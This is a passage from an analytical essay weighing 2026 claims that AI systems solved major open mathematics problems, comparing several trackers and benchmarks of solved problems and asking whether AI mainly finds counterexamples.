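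On 20 November the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, but according to Torres, about eight hours after posting it Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. So AI was also becoming useful for checking proofs that had no Lean version.

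Two more major results followed within days. The first concerned VP versus VNP, the question of whether one calculation is fundamentally harder than another that looks almost the same. For a grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and people had been trying since the late 1970s to prove that none exists.

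On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions. "AI-written" means that the models produced the text, but it doesn't indicate how much mathematical advice they received.

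A day later, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about routes along the edges of flat-sided shapes. On a cube, three edges are enough to get from any corner to the opposite one. The conjecture was that for similar shapes in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to get between any two corners is bounded by a fixed power of the number of sides. Huiberts (2026), an optimization researcher, writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the disproof had passed Lean, a program that checks proofs.

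OpenAI released it together with a fast new algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best point in a shape of this kind. The standard simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner, so it must be slow on shapes where every route is long. The new algorithm therefore can't work just by following edges.

### A guided search and a single prompt

Torres summarizes a Quanta Magazine article by Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of guidance with the October release, where most results came from a single prompt. If each attempt takes three hours, one ChatGPT Pro account running continuously could be used for nearly 3,000 attempts in a year, while a person can guide only a handful of projects like the Riemann one.

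The closest thing to a direct comparison is on the Riemann hypothesis itself. OpenAI's model had a partial result in October, and Alpöge and Claude had a full proof by 20 November. Alpöge's involvement may not explain the difference, because the two projects used different models and probably very different amounts of computing. OpenAI also hasn't said how much guidance went into its partial result, and Alpöge could read OpenAI's paper for the last six weeks of his work.

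The comparison suggests that single prompts were enough for a small share of a long list of hard problems, while experts still worked on the problems that somebody particularly wanted to solve. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an exception, if Anthropic's account is complete. The hypothesis was among the central assumptions of its field, and the model found the core idea of the refutation on its own.

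### Whether the thesis needs autonomous results

If djbinder means that mathematicians solve open problems much faster with AI than without it, it doesn't matter how the credit is divided between them. Alpöge had no comparable success with the hypothesis before he had Claude, and neither had anyone else in the previous 167 years.

The essay opens with a stronger claim, that AI systems themselves have become superhuman at finding solutions. Only autonomous results are direct evidence for this. In the best human year on this list, people solved an average of two problems every six months, so three autonomous solutions among the 32 would beat the human record, even if people had steered the other 29.

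The headline total doesn't separate the two kinds of result, so it can't show that there were three, but the October release makes that very likely. According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that ProofAtlas ranks as the most important. That is a different list, and some of the papers may have errors or hidden guidance. But djbinder would be wrong about autonomous output only if nearly all the papers on well-known problems had one of those flaws.

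It is harder to say whether AI no longer needs an expert's help on the very hardest problems. One could test this by giving the same Claude model the Riemann hypothesis with the same computing power, no hints and no access to Alpöge's proof. The model would have to be one trained before 20 November, since later ones may well have learned the answer.

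## Whether other counts agree

When djbinder published, several other people were already counting AI's mathematical results, using problems chosen in other ways. Four of these counts are large enough to compare with djbinder's 32 solutions out of 100. They differ in how they judge importance and, more basically, in whether readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

### Equal successes, unequal attempts

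Suppose AI system A solves ten of the 20 open problems it tries, and system B solves ten of 1,000. A catalogue of solved problems would list ten for each, so the two systems would look equally good, although A succeeds half the time and B only 1% of the time. At $300 an attempt, a solution costs $600 from A and $30,000 from B.

If both systems tried the same 100 new problems of similar difficulty, A should solve about 50 and B about one. There is a 37% chance that B would solve none.

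A catalogue can also grow without any system improving. If people try B on twice as many problems, its successes double even though it still fails 99% of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a similar success rate from early 2026. In a database where Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked attempts at Erdős problems, AI succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time.

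A list fixed in advance avoids this because the unsolved problems stay on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* compares such a list to preregistration in medicine, where researchers write down what a trial will measure before it starts. The list stops companies from quietly dropping problems they failed to solve, and sceptics from deciding after a problem is solved that it had never mattered.

By this standard, djbinder's list falls in between. It includes unsolved problems, but djbinder compiled it after most of the solutions had appeared. It also doesn't show whether AI failed to solve a given problem or was never tried on it, which would require a record of the attempts.

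### VibeMathed

The website VibeMathed catalogues open problems solved with AI's help. Its editors choose some results by hand, import full solutions of Erdős problems from a page that Tao maintains, and review submissions from readers. Every entry needs a primary source, and a paper doesn't qualify if AI only wrote the text, drew figures or ran routine checks.

The catalogue had 14 entries for the period up to the end of 2025, 66 by the end of March 2026, 258 by the middle of the year and 510 by 9 August. That is about 0.6 new results a day in the first quarter, 2.1 in the second and 6.3 in the next 40 days, so the daily rate rose tenfold in about half a year.

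The site opened only in July 2026, so a reader objected that adding older results afterwards might have exaggerated the acceleration. The reply was that the tracking is complete from November 2025 onward. The earliest entry dates from July 2025, a year before the site opened, so the editors evidently date results by when they appeared. Adding an old result therefore raises the earlier count and makes the acceleration look smaller.

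Editors looking back may miss obscure results that they would have caught at the time. For this to explain the whole rise since the spring, they would need to have missed about 380 results from April to June, twice as many as they found. That seems unlikely, though a smaller number is plausible. The rise could also be due to people trying AI on many more problems, which is harder to rule out because the catalogue doesn't include failed attempts.

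VibeMathed also scores how much each problem mattered to mathematicians before anyone solved it. The Riemann hypothesis gets 100 and a typical Erdős problem gets 10. Fame, decades of failed attempts and the amount of mathematics that depends on the answer raise the score, but difficulty alone does not. The scores are useful for ranking problems but not for adding them up, because ten typical Erdős problems would then equal one Riemann hypothesis.

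On this scale, the most significant problem that AI had helped solve rose quickly:

- 37 in early May, for a problem posed by the mathematician Michel Talagrand
- 40 later that month, for the unit distance problem
- 55 in July, for the cycle double cover conjecture
- 65 later in July, for the Jacobian conjecture

Navier–Stokes scores 85 to 90 on the scale, and AI reached the top in November with the Riemann hypothesis. This supports djbinder's claim that the change went well beyond minor problems. The people or models scoring a problem are supposed to ignore its solution, but they score it after it is solved, when the headlines may influence them.

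The site also grades how well each result has been checked. Its two highest grades are for Lean proofs whose statement an independent person has confirmed, and for results approved by named experts with no stake in them. It doesn't rank one above the other, because the two kinds of check catch different mistakes. The lower grades are for results confirmed by the site or a recognized problem list, then Lean proofs with an unaudited statement, then results without independent review, and finally disputed or withdrawn claims. In early August the number of results without independent checks was growing rapidly. The 510 entries are therefore better evidence of how much AI was producing than of how much mathematicians had accepted.

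### The Erdős problems site

Bloom's website also lists open problems. He started it in 2023 for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. Some of them had been solved years earlier. By August 2026 the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

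*Erdős problems in the AI era* uses saved copies to track the site's database. On 17 October 2026 the database had 576 resolved problems and 645 unresolved ones. The resolved total had grown by 224 since September 2025, but 54 of those problems were already resolved when they entered the database. There were 177 changes from unresolved to resolved, and a few corrections in the other direction. The changes to resolved averaged about 13 a month, two or three times the earlier pace, which is far less than djbinder's 70-fold jump.

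The timing is even more of a problem for djbinder. The database has 96 changes to "resolved" from October 2025 to March 2026 but only 75 from April to September, when AI was solving much more famous problems.

One reason is that a status change may come from finding an old proof. The busiest months, with 28 changes each, were October 2025 and January 2026. In October, GPT-5 was finding forgotten solutions in the literature. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported solving four Erdős problems. It also reported finding existing solutions to nine more, which improved the site's records but added no new theorems.

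The updates can also be late. By October 17, the tracker had no status changes for that month, although the October release had included solutions to several of the site's hardest problems. Some people had also stopped trying to solve the problems. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that "there is no point anymore" now that AI has started solving them. If AI drives people away, the combined total of human and AI solutions rises by less than the number AI contributes.

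Despite progress, the number of unresolved problems barely changed, from 640 to 645, because Bloom kept adding new ones. The database is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, though it is a good guide to what remains open.

Solved problems can be hard to count even when the number of attempts is known. In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some parts or variants of the same problem. The nine solutions concerned seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

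### Bloom's shortlist of 68

Bloom had criticized using his own site to measure AI progress. Many of the problems that AI solved had been obscure until the site revived them, and their solutions were small modifications of well-known techniques. In August 2026, he therefore chose 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult open Erdős problems, about a tenth of those remaining, for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. A solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

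Problem 1, which dates from 1931, gives an idea of the standard. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Repeated doubling works, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed that the answer is no, because the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

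Adamczewski and Bloom reported the failures in their own experiments in unusual detail. They gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, using more than $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per solution. It also made 172 full attempts at 56 of the other problems without solving any.

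An AI's success rate depends heavily on which problems are on the list. First Proof (2026) tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have already solved but not published, and in October Astra answered seven of the ten correctly for a total of $36. Those problems had solutions of at most 12 pages and didn't require a Lean proof. Astra's 3% on Bloom's list and 70% on First Proof's are both fair results, but we can't infer from either how likely it is to solve an arbitrary open problem.

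Epoch AI concluded on 1 September that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon", but this was soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from the October release, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. The total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

The earlier status changes give a rough idea of how many problems people might have solved without AI. If an average of 500 problems were open on Bloom's site from January 2024 to August 2025, the 111 changes amount to about 1.1% a month. At that rate, people would have solved about two of his 68 problems in three months. The actual total was more than seven times as high, and the comparison favors people because Bloom had picked out the harder problems.

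The list has some double counting, since its 68 formal statements come from 65 problems. Three of the statements give different answers, 5, 6 and 7, to the question of how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour, so proving one would settle all three. Seven of the problems also concern the same kind of set, though Bloom would be surprised if one insight settled them all. These overlaps could change the total by a few, but they can't explain 17 solutions.

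### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI has another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers. A problem in the lowest tier, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

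A computer program must be able to check the answer, usually without Lean. For example, one problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. In the two-row version, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) match only in the first place. To check a proposed grid, the program compares 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes very little time. Finding a valid grid is much harder, because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it.

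This method can confirm that an object exists but not that it doesn't. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. On a list of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems, so even a perfect system might solve only 30. The method also excludes most of the famous results of 2026. Romik notes in Epoch AI's commentary that the Riemann hypothesis couldn't be on the list, because a program could check a disproof but not a general proof.

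On 11 August Epoch AI marked one of the list's major problems as solved by humans. The task was to find a polynomial whose solutions have a particular set of symmetries, called M23. M23 was the last of the 26 exceptional building blocks of symmetry for which nobody had found such a polynomial. AI had contributed, but one of the solvers said "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". Under the rules at the time, AI got credit only for work it had done autonomously. On 12 August Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, although the Anthropic researcher who reported the solution had attributed it to a team of three people and Claude.

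On 16 September Epoch AI added a third category, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It moved several problems into the new category and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. AI's total could therefore have risen that day through relabelling alone. djbinder also grouped AI solutions with those that people found with heavy AI assistance.

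At least two of the benchmark's problems had been solved by mid-August, and several were relabelled a month later. This supports the claim that AI can solve open problems on a list chosen in advance, but it is much weaker evidence about the pace. The list is small, and although it is called "fixed", it has changed. In March Epoch AI removed a problem for which AI had already produced a solution, because the company judged that no solution would be worth publishing. In July it dropped three more, two because their checking programs were unreliable and one because it wasn't notable enough.

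The removals may all have been justified, but removing a problem after AI has solved it can make AI's record look worse. Epoch AI also stopped showing failed attempts on the website in June, so readers can see which problems are unsolved but not how often AI has tried them.

### ProofAtlas

ProofAtlas includes problems from 17 subjects and covers far more of mathematics than the Erdős lists do. Its 6 October edition ranks the top 500 of 1,273 problems. AI models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important, considering their influence within and beyond their fields, their fame and their practical impact. The site gives full weight to judgments by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and slightly less to those by GLM and DeepSeek, two Chinese model families.

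A common way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is to give each problem a positive score, choosing the scores that best fit all the judgements. The method assumes that a problem with score a beats one with score b with probability a / (a + b), so a problem with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four. ProofAtlas also recalculated its ranking 1,000 times from random samples of the comparisons to see how much each rank moved. This measures how stable the models' judgements are, but it can't detect a bias that all the models share, such as one towards problems that get a lot of coverage in their training data.

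The site doesn't keep a running total of solved problems. New editions leave out resolved problems, so counting successes requires following one edition over time. The status labels don't help much, because only 148 of the 500 entries have a separately dated status note. The best available figure is Leech and colleagues' count of 90 apparent proofs in the October release. That is 18% of the list, all from one company on one day, though the count relies partly on papers that nobody had fully checked.

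These successes can't all come from the kind of mathematics Erdős liked. Only 34 of the 500 problems are in combinatorics and discrete geometry, compared with 117 in number theory and arithmetic geometry and 73 in geometry and topology. Even if OpenAI had solved all 34, at least 56 of its solutions would have come from other subjects.

The site has an interest in AI doing well, because it also hosts AI agents that look for proofs and ProofAtlas promotes their results. But the ranking doesn't depend on which problems those agents solved, and the 90 solutions came from OpenAI.

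In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň list problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and estimate the probability that each now has a public solution. This method is better for unchecked results. Adding the probabilities would give an expected total, so ten problems at 95% and four at 50% would count as 11.5 solutions. djbinder could treat doubtful cases the same way instead of having to include or exclude each one.

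### Where the counts agree

The table lists Bloom's shortlist separately from his full site because the two give such different impressions.

| Count | How problems are chosen | How they are weighted | Are failures visible? | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder | Most mentions in papers | Equally within the top 100 | Unsolved problems, but not attempts | 32 of 100 solved in about six months |
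| ProofAtlas | AI models' judgement of importance | Ranked from 1 to 500 | Unsolved problems, but not attempts | Apparent proofs of 90 of 500 in the October release |
| VibeMathed | AI has helped solve them | Significance score up to 100 | No | 510 entries by 9 August |
| Erdős problems site | Erdős posed or promoted them | Equally | Unsolved problems, but few attempts | 576 resolved and 645 unresolved on 17 October |
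| Bloom's shortlist | One expert's choice, in advance | Equally | Yes, for Epoch AI's own attempts | 17 of 68 solved by 29 October |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Experts' choice, in advance, if a program can check the answer | Four tiers | Unsolved problems; attempts hidden since June | At least two solved by mid-August; several relabelled in September |

Bloom's shortlist best supports djbinder's count. About 69 of djbinder's problems were still open before the recent wave, and 32 of those were solved in six months, or almost 8% a month. On Bloom's list, 17 problems were solved in at most three months, or at least 8% a month. The close match is partly luck, but two lists chosen on quite different principles, one of them before the solutions appeared, give roughly the same pace.

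These counts are not fully independent, because some of the same results appear in several of them. The October release supplied all 90 solutions on ProofAtlas's list and many of those on Bloom's, and it presumably contributed to djbinder's total. A serious error in how OpenAI checked its papers would affect all three counts. It would affect Bloom's list the least, because OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of the solutions on it.

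Solutions may also come in bursts followed by lulls, as Bloom and Litt both predicted in Epoch AI's commentary before most of the autumn's results. Bloom expected each new model to bring a new class of problems within reach. A six-month window that contains the October release could therefore have many more solutions than the next one, even if AI keeps improving.

The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026), and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. This suggests that the change wasn't limited to a few company announcements, though some of the rise could come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

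None of the four counts can be used to test djbinder's comparison with the years from 1992 to 2025, because the oldest, Bloom's site, began in 2023. A better test would use a list that mathematicians published long before AI could help. The Millennium Prize problems are a small example. People solved one of the seven in the nearly 26 years from the announcement of the prizes to the start of 2026, and AI helped solve two more in 2026. That is about a 50-fold increase in the yearly rate, similar to djbinder's, but with only three solutions the figure could easily have been half or double that.

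## Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

AI could solve many open problems while being good at only a narrow part of mathematics. A computer can look for a counterexample by quickly testing a great many objects, whereas a proof may require a new theory. If most of AI's successes in 2026 came from such searches, they would be much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of mathematics.

### Gowers on what language models do well

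Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, makes the best case for something like this view. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed on 12 August that AI had solved almost all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples. His examples were the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and two of the ten results that OpenAI had just announced.

One of those two was a group (an abstract system of symmetries) that is not sofic, which means roughly that it can't be closely approximated by rearrangements of a finite set. The other can be described in terms of guests at a party. If any two guests are either friends or strangers, then any six include three mutual friends or three mutual strangers. OpenAI proved that, with k kinds of relationship instead of two, the number of guests needed to guarantee three who all share the same relationship grows faster than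 exponentially in k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

He knew that language models could prove difficult general statements too, but thought their best theorems were mostly not on the level of their best counterexamples. He doubted that the models were especially suited to finding counterexamples. They can draw on a huge amount of mathematics and work very fast, so he guessed that they do best when a problem can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas until one works.

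Some ways of finding an example take little judgement, such as going through a stock of standard objects or picking one at random. It takes more judgement to make a guess, work out why it fails and use that to make a better guess, since this only helps if the guesses are getting closer to a working example. Gowers called this judgement a "nose" for progress, and thought people still had a better one than AI.

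Ruling out bad options can matter more than speed when a solution takes many steps. Suppose that each step offers ten plausible ways to continue and that only one path of 12 steps reaches the answer, so there are 10^12 possible paths. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the ten options at each step has only 2^12, or 4,096, paths to check. A machine that works a million times faster but rules out nothing would still take about 240 times as long as the mathematician. On a problem with only six steps, the machine would be 64 times faster.

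Gowers's evidence was partly his own experience with GPT-5.6 Pro. He often got the reply that it hadn't answered his question but had reduced it to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He could also see why a sense of which directions are promising might be hard to learn. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model trained on them rarely sees which directions people abandoned, and a very fast machine has less need to be selective about what it tries.

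He still expected AI to overcome this, probably quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticized another outlet for summarizing him as calling language models poor creative thinkers, a much stronger claim than he made.

### Why Erdős problems fell first

The early results also depended on which problems people gave to AI. Many came from Erdős's list. Quanta Magazine says the main reason is that most of his problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, so a model of uneven ability was likely to solve some of them.

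Erdős's problems were also convenient to work on. They were scattered over more than 1,000 papers, but Bloom's website had them in one place, with the ambiguous ones cleaned up. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta that AI companies realized the site could effectively serve as a benchmark.

Two amateurs, the undergraduate Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Price would then give the model's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until he had a solution that looked workable. This is close to the style Gowers describes, though Price was looking for proofs as well as counterexamples.

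Combinatorics has many questions about whether an arrangement with some unusual property exists. A large group of early results from that field would include many examples and counterexamples, even if AI were not especially good at finding them.

### The top-300 comparison

To test the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples on a broader set of problems, djbinder looked at the 300 that papers mention most. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among them, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade. djbinder concluded that there was no support for the idea.

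Each of these shares probably comes from only a few dozen results. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 AI results and 40 human ones, with ten counterexamples in each group. The shares would then be 20% for AI and 25% for people. If AI and people were equally inclined to find counterexamples, chance would produce a gap of at least five percentage points, in either direction, more than half the time. The 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so the true AI share could be anywhere from 22 points below the human share to 12 points above it.

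A five-point gap would need about 530 results in each group to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The list has only 300 problems, so the gap would be unconvincing even if someone solved them all. djbinder's figures therefore don't show that AI finds relatively fewer counterexamples than people do.

These counts are much better evidence against the literal claim that AI *mainly* finds counterexamples. If each solution had an even chance of being a counterexample, the probability of seeing ten or fewer among 50 would be about 1 in 80,000. Even in a smaller sample of 30, the probability of seeing six or fewer would be about 1 in 1,400.

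A larger difficulty is that the share of AI's solutions that are counterexamples depends on how many problems have counterexamples, as well as on how good AI is at finding them. Suppose a list of 100 problems includes 20 that a counterexample would settle, and AI solves ten of those and 40 of the other 80. Its success rate is 50% on both kinds, and counterexamples make up a fifth of its solutions. Now suppose only ten of the 100 problems have counterexamples, and AI finds all ten and solves 40 of the other 90. Counterexamples still make up a fifth of its solutions, but AI is more than twice as successful at finding them as at solving the rest. Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing how many of the unsolved problems have counterexamples, and that number is unknown.

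People may also choose problems that suit AI. Anderson asked Claude which three problems on a list in algebraic combinatorics were most promising for AI to attempt on its own. AI then apparently solved two of them in a couple of hours each, with no mathematical advice from him. If most users choose problems this way, the mix of solutions reflects their choices as well as the models' abilities.

### The October release and the famous results

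In the larger October release, Leech and colleagues report that 78 of 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. The margin of error is only about four points, and the share is almost the same as djbinder's.

However, the 372 include partial results, which are more likely to be proofs, because a partial result typically proves a special case while a counterexample usually settles the whole question. If all 78 counterexamples were among the roughly 234 full solutions, they would be about a third of those solutions, still far from a majority. That share is higher than djbinder's figure for people, although the two sets of problems are different.

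After Gowers wrote, the most famous results were also no longer mainly counterexamples. His remark about AI's best theorems was out of date within two months, when OpenAI published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Famous counterexamples also appeared in this period, including those for Navier–Stokes and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

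### What counts as a counterexample

All these figures depend on somebody sorting the results, and Gowers shows that this is harder than it sounds. He compares two theorems:

- There is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes (Vinogradov).
- There is a number c above zero such that, for every n, some two ways of measuring length in n dimensions are at least cn apart on a standard scale (Gluskin).

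Both results have the same logical form, starting with "there is a number", then "every", then the existence of certain objects. But mathematicians think of Vinogradov's result as a general theorem and Gluskin's as an example, because the difficulty lies in different places. Vinogradov had to deal with an arbitrary odd number, while Gluskin could choose his two ways of measuring length, and cleverly picked them at random.

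Gowers thinks people call an object a counterexample when it disproves something they had good reason to believe. Few experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic, so he would call OpenAI's non-sofic group an example, although OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample. He had once worked on an equivalent form of the party problem and had weakly expected the answer that OpenAI found, so for him that was an example too, though it was a counterexample for people who had expected the opposite.

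The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also hard to classify. It was a faster method for 3-SAT, which is a counterexample by the plain definition, but many people would call it a new algorithm. In the illustrative sample of 50 AI results, moving three from new algorithms to counterexamples would raise the counterexample share to 26%, above the share for people.

People also look for objects in the middle of a proof. For example, to show that everything with property P has property Q, they may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depends on a construction that Dana Moshkovitz found alien. If AI is good at finding unusual objects, that should help it prove theorems too.

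### Disproofs that need theory

The Jacobian conjecture fits the idea of AI as a searcher quite well. Schneier and Rafi write that the hard part was finding the counterexample among many possibilities. They think the AI combined some kind of learned intuition with extensive computation.

The unit distance conjecture needed much more theory. Erdős started from a square grid of n points with neighbours one unit apart. A large grid has about 2n pairs at that distance, but about 8n pairs at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives four times as many unit distances. Choosing better distances for larger grids makes the number of unit distances grow slightly faster than n.

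Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. Because the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows, disproving it takes an infinite family of arrangements, not just a single set of points, and a proof that they exceed this bound for some ε.

An internal OpenAI model found such a family using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems beyond the whole numbers. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which nine mathematicians simplified and discussed the proof. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, called it "definitely an intimidating construction". Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended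 acceptance without hesitation.

Sorting results into proofs and counterexamples doesn't measure their depth, since it would put this one in the same category as the easily checked Jacobian counterexample.

### How original the proofs are

A proof can also be less original than its conclusion. OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was the first to exclude zeros from a whole strip. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. But the paper presenting the result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues also quote a commentator who found "nothing much" original in it.

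Gowers had noticed a similar pattern by August. Experts were often amazed that AI had solved a problem, then looked more closely and decided that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable human expert could have found it quite easily with the right small hint. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) had likewise reported in May that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. But a small hint can be hard to think of, and some of these problems had been open for decades.

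AI had already produced some proofs rather than counterexamples. Price, for example, used AI to solve an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had used standard techniques, according to Physics World, but this one departed from the probability-based approach that people had followed since Erdős and gave a correct proof in less than a page. It is hard to attribute such a short proof to brute force, although a long search may have preceded it.

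The October proof about Hilbert's tenth problem also took an unusual approach. Leech and colleagues explain that the question about fractions had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula. OpenAI's model found an argument that doesn't need such a definition. That suggests some originality, provided that the two other papers the argument relies on are correct.

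Another sign of a good idea is that people can reuse it. Bloom and three colleagues used techniques related to the unit distance proof to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture says that any large set of numbers must have very many different pairwise sums or products. They found sets of real numbers whose counts of different sums and products both grow more slowly than the conjecture predicts.

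Aaronson predicted on 9 October that once mathematicians understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them. People had understood hardly any of the proofs by then.

The Riemann proof is even harder to judge. Three days after it appeared, Calegari wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that he was looking forward to learning more about it "as we collectively come to understand it". Alpöge admitted that his figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages and that he expected most of it to be unnecessary. Much of the proof may therefore be padding around a few ideas, which could be old or new.

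Gowers suggested testing for originality by giving problems to weaker models trained on less of the mathematical literature, because a surprising idea from one of the best models may come from an obscure paper in its training data. He said he would be convinced by a result like the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each of n directions without any three being in line (including lines that wrap around the edges). The best upper limits had stayed close to 3^n, and the new proof brought them down to about 2.76^n by a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying. Others soon found many more uses for the method.

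He wanted to see an AI proof as surprising as that one, with a method that seemed natural in hindsight. He had read the unit distance proof months before he set this standard, so he evidently didn't think it was enough. The Riemann proof is the obvious next candidate, and others have already extended its method, but nobody can judge whether its argument seems natural until they understand it.
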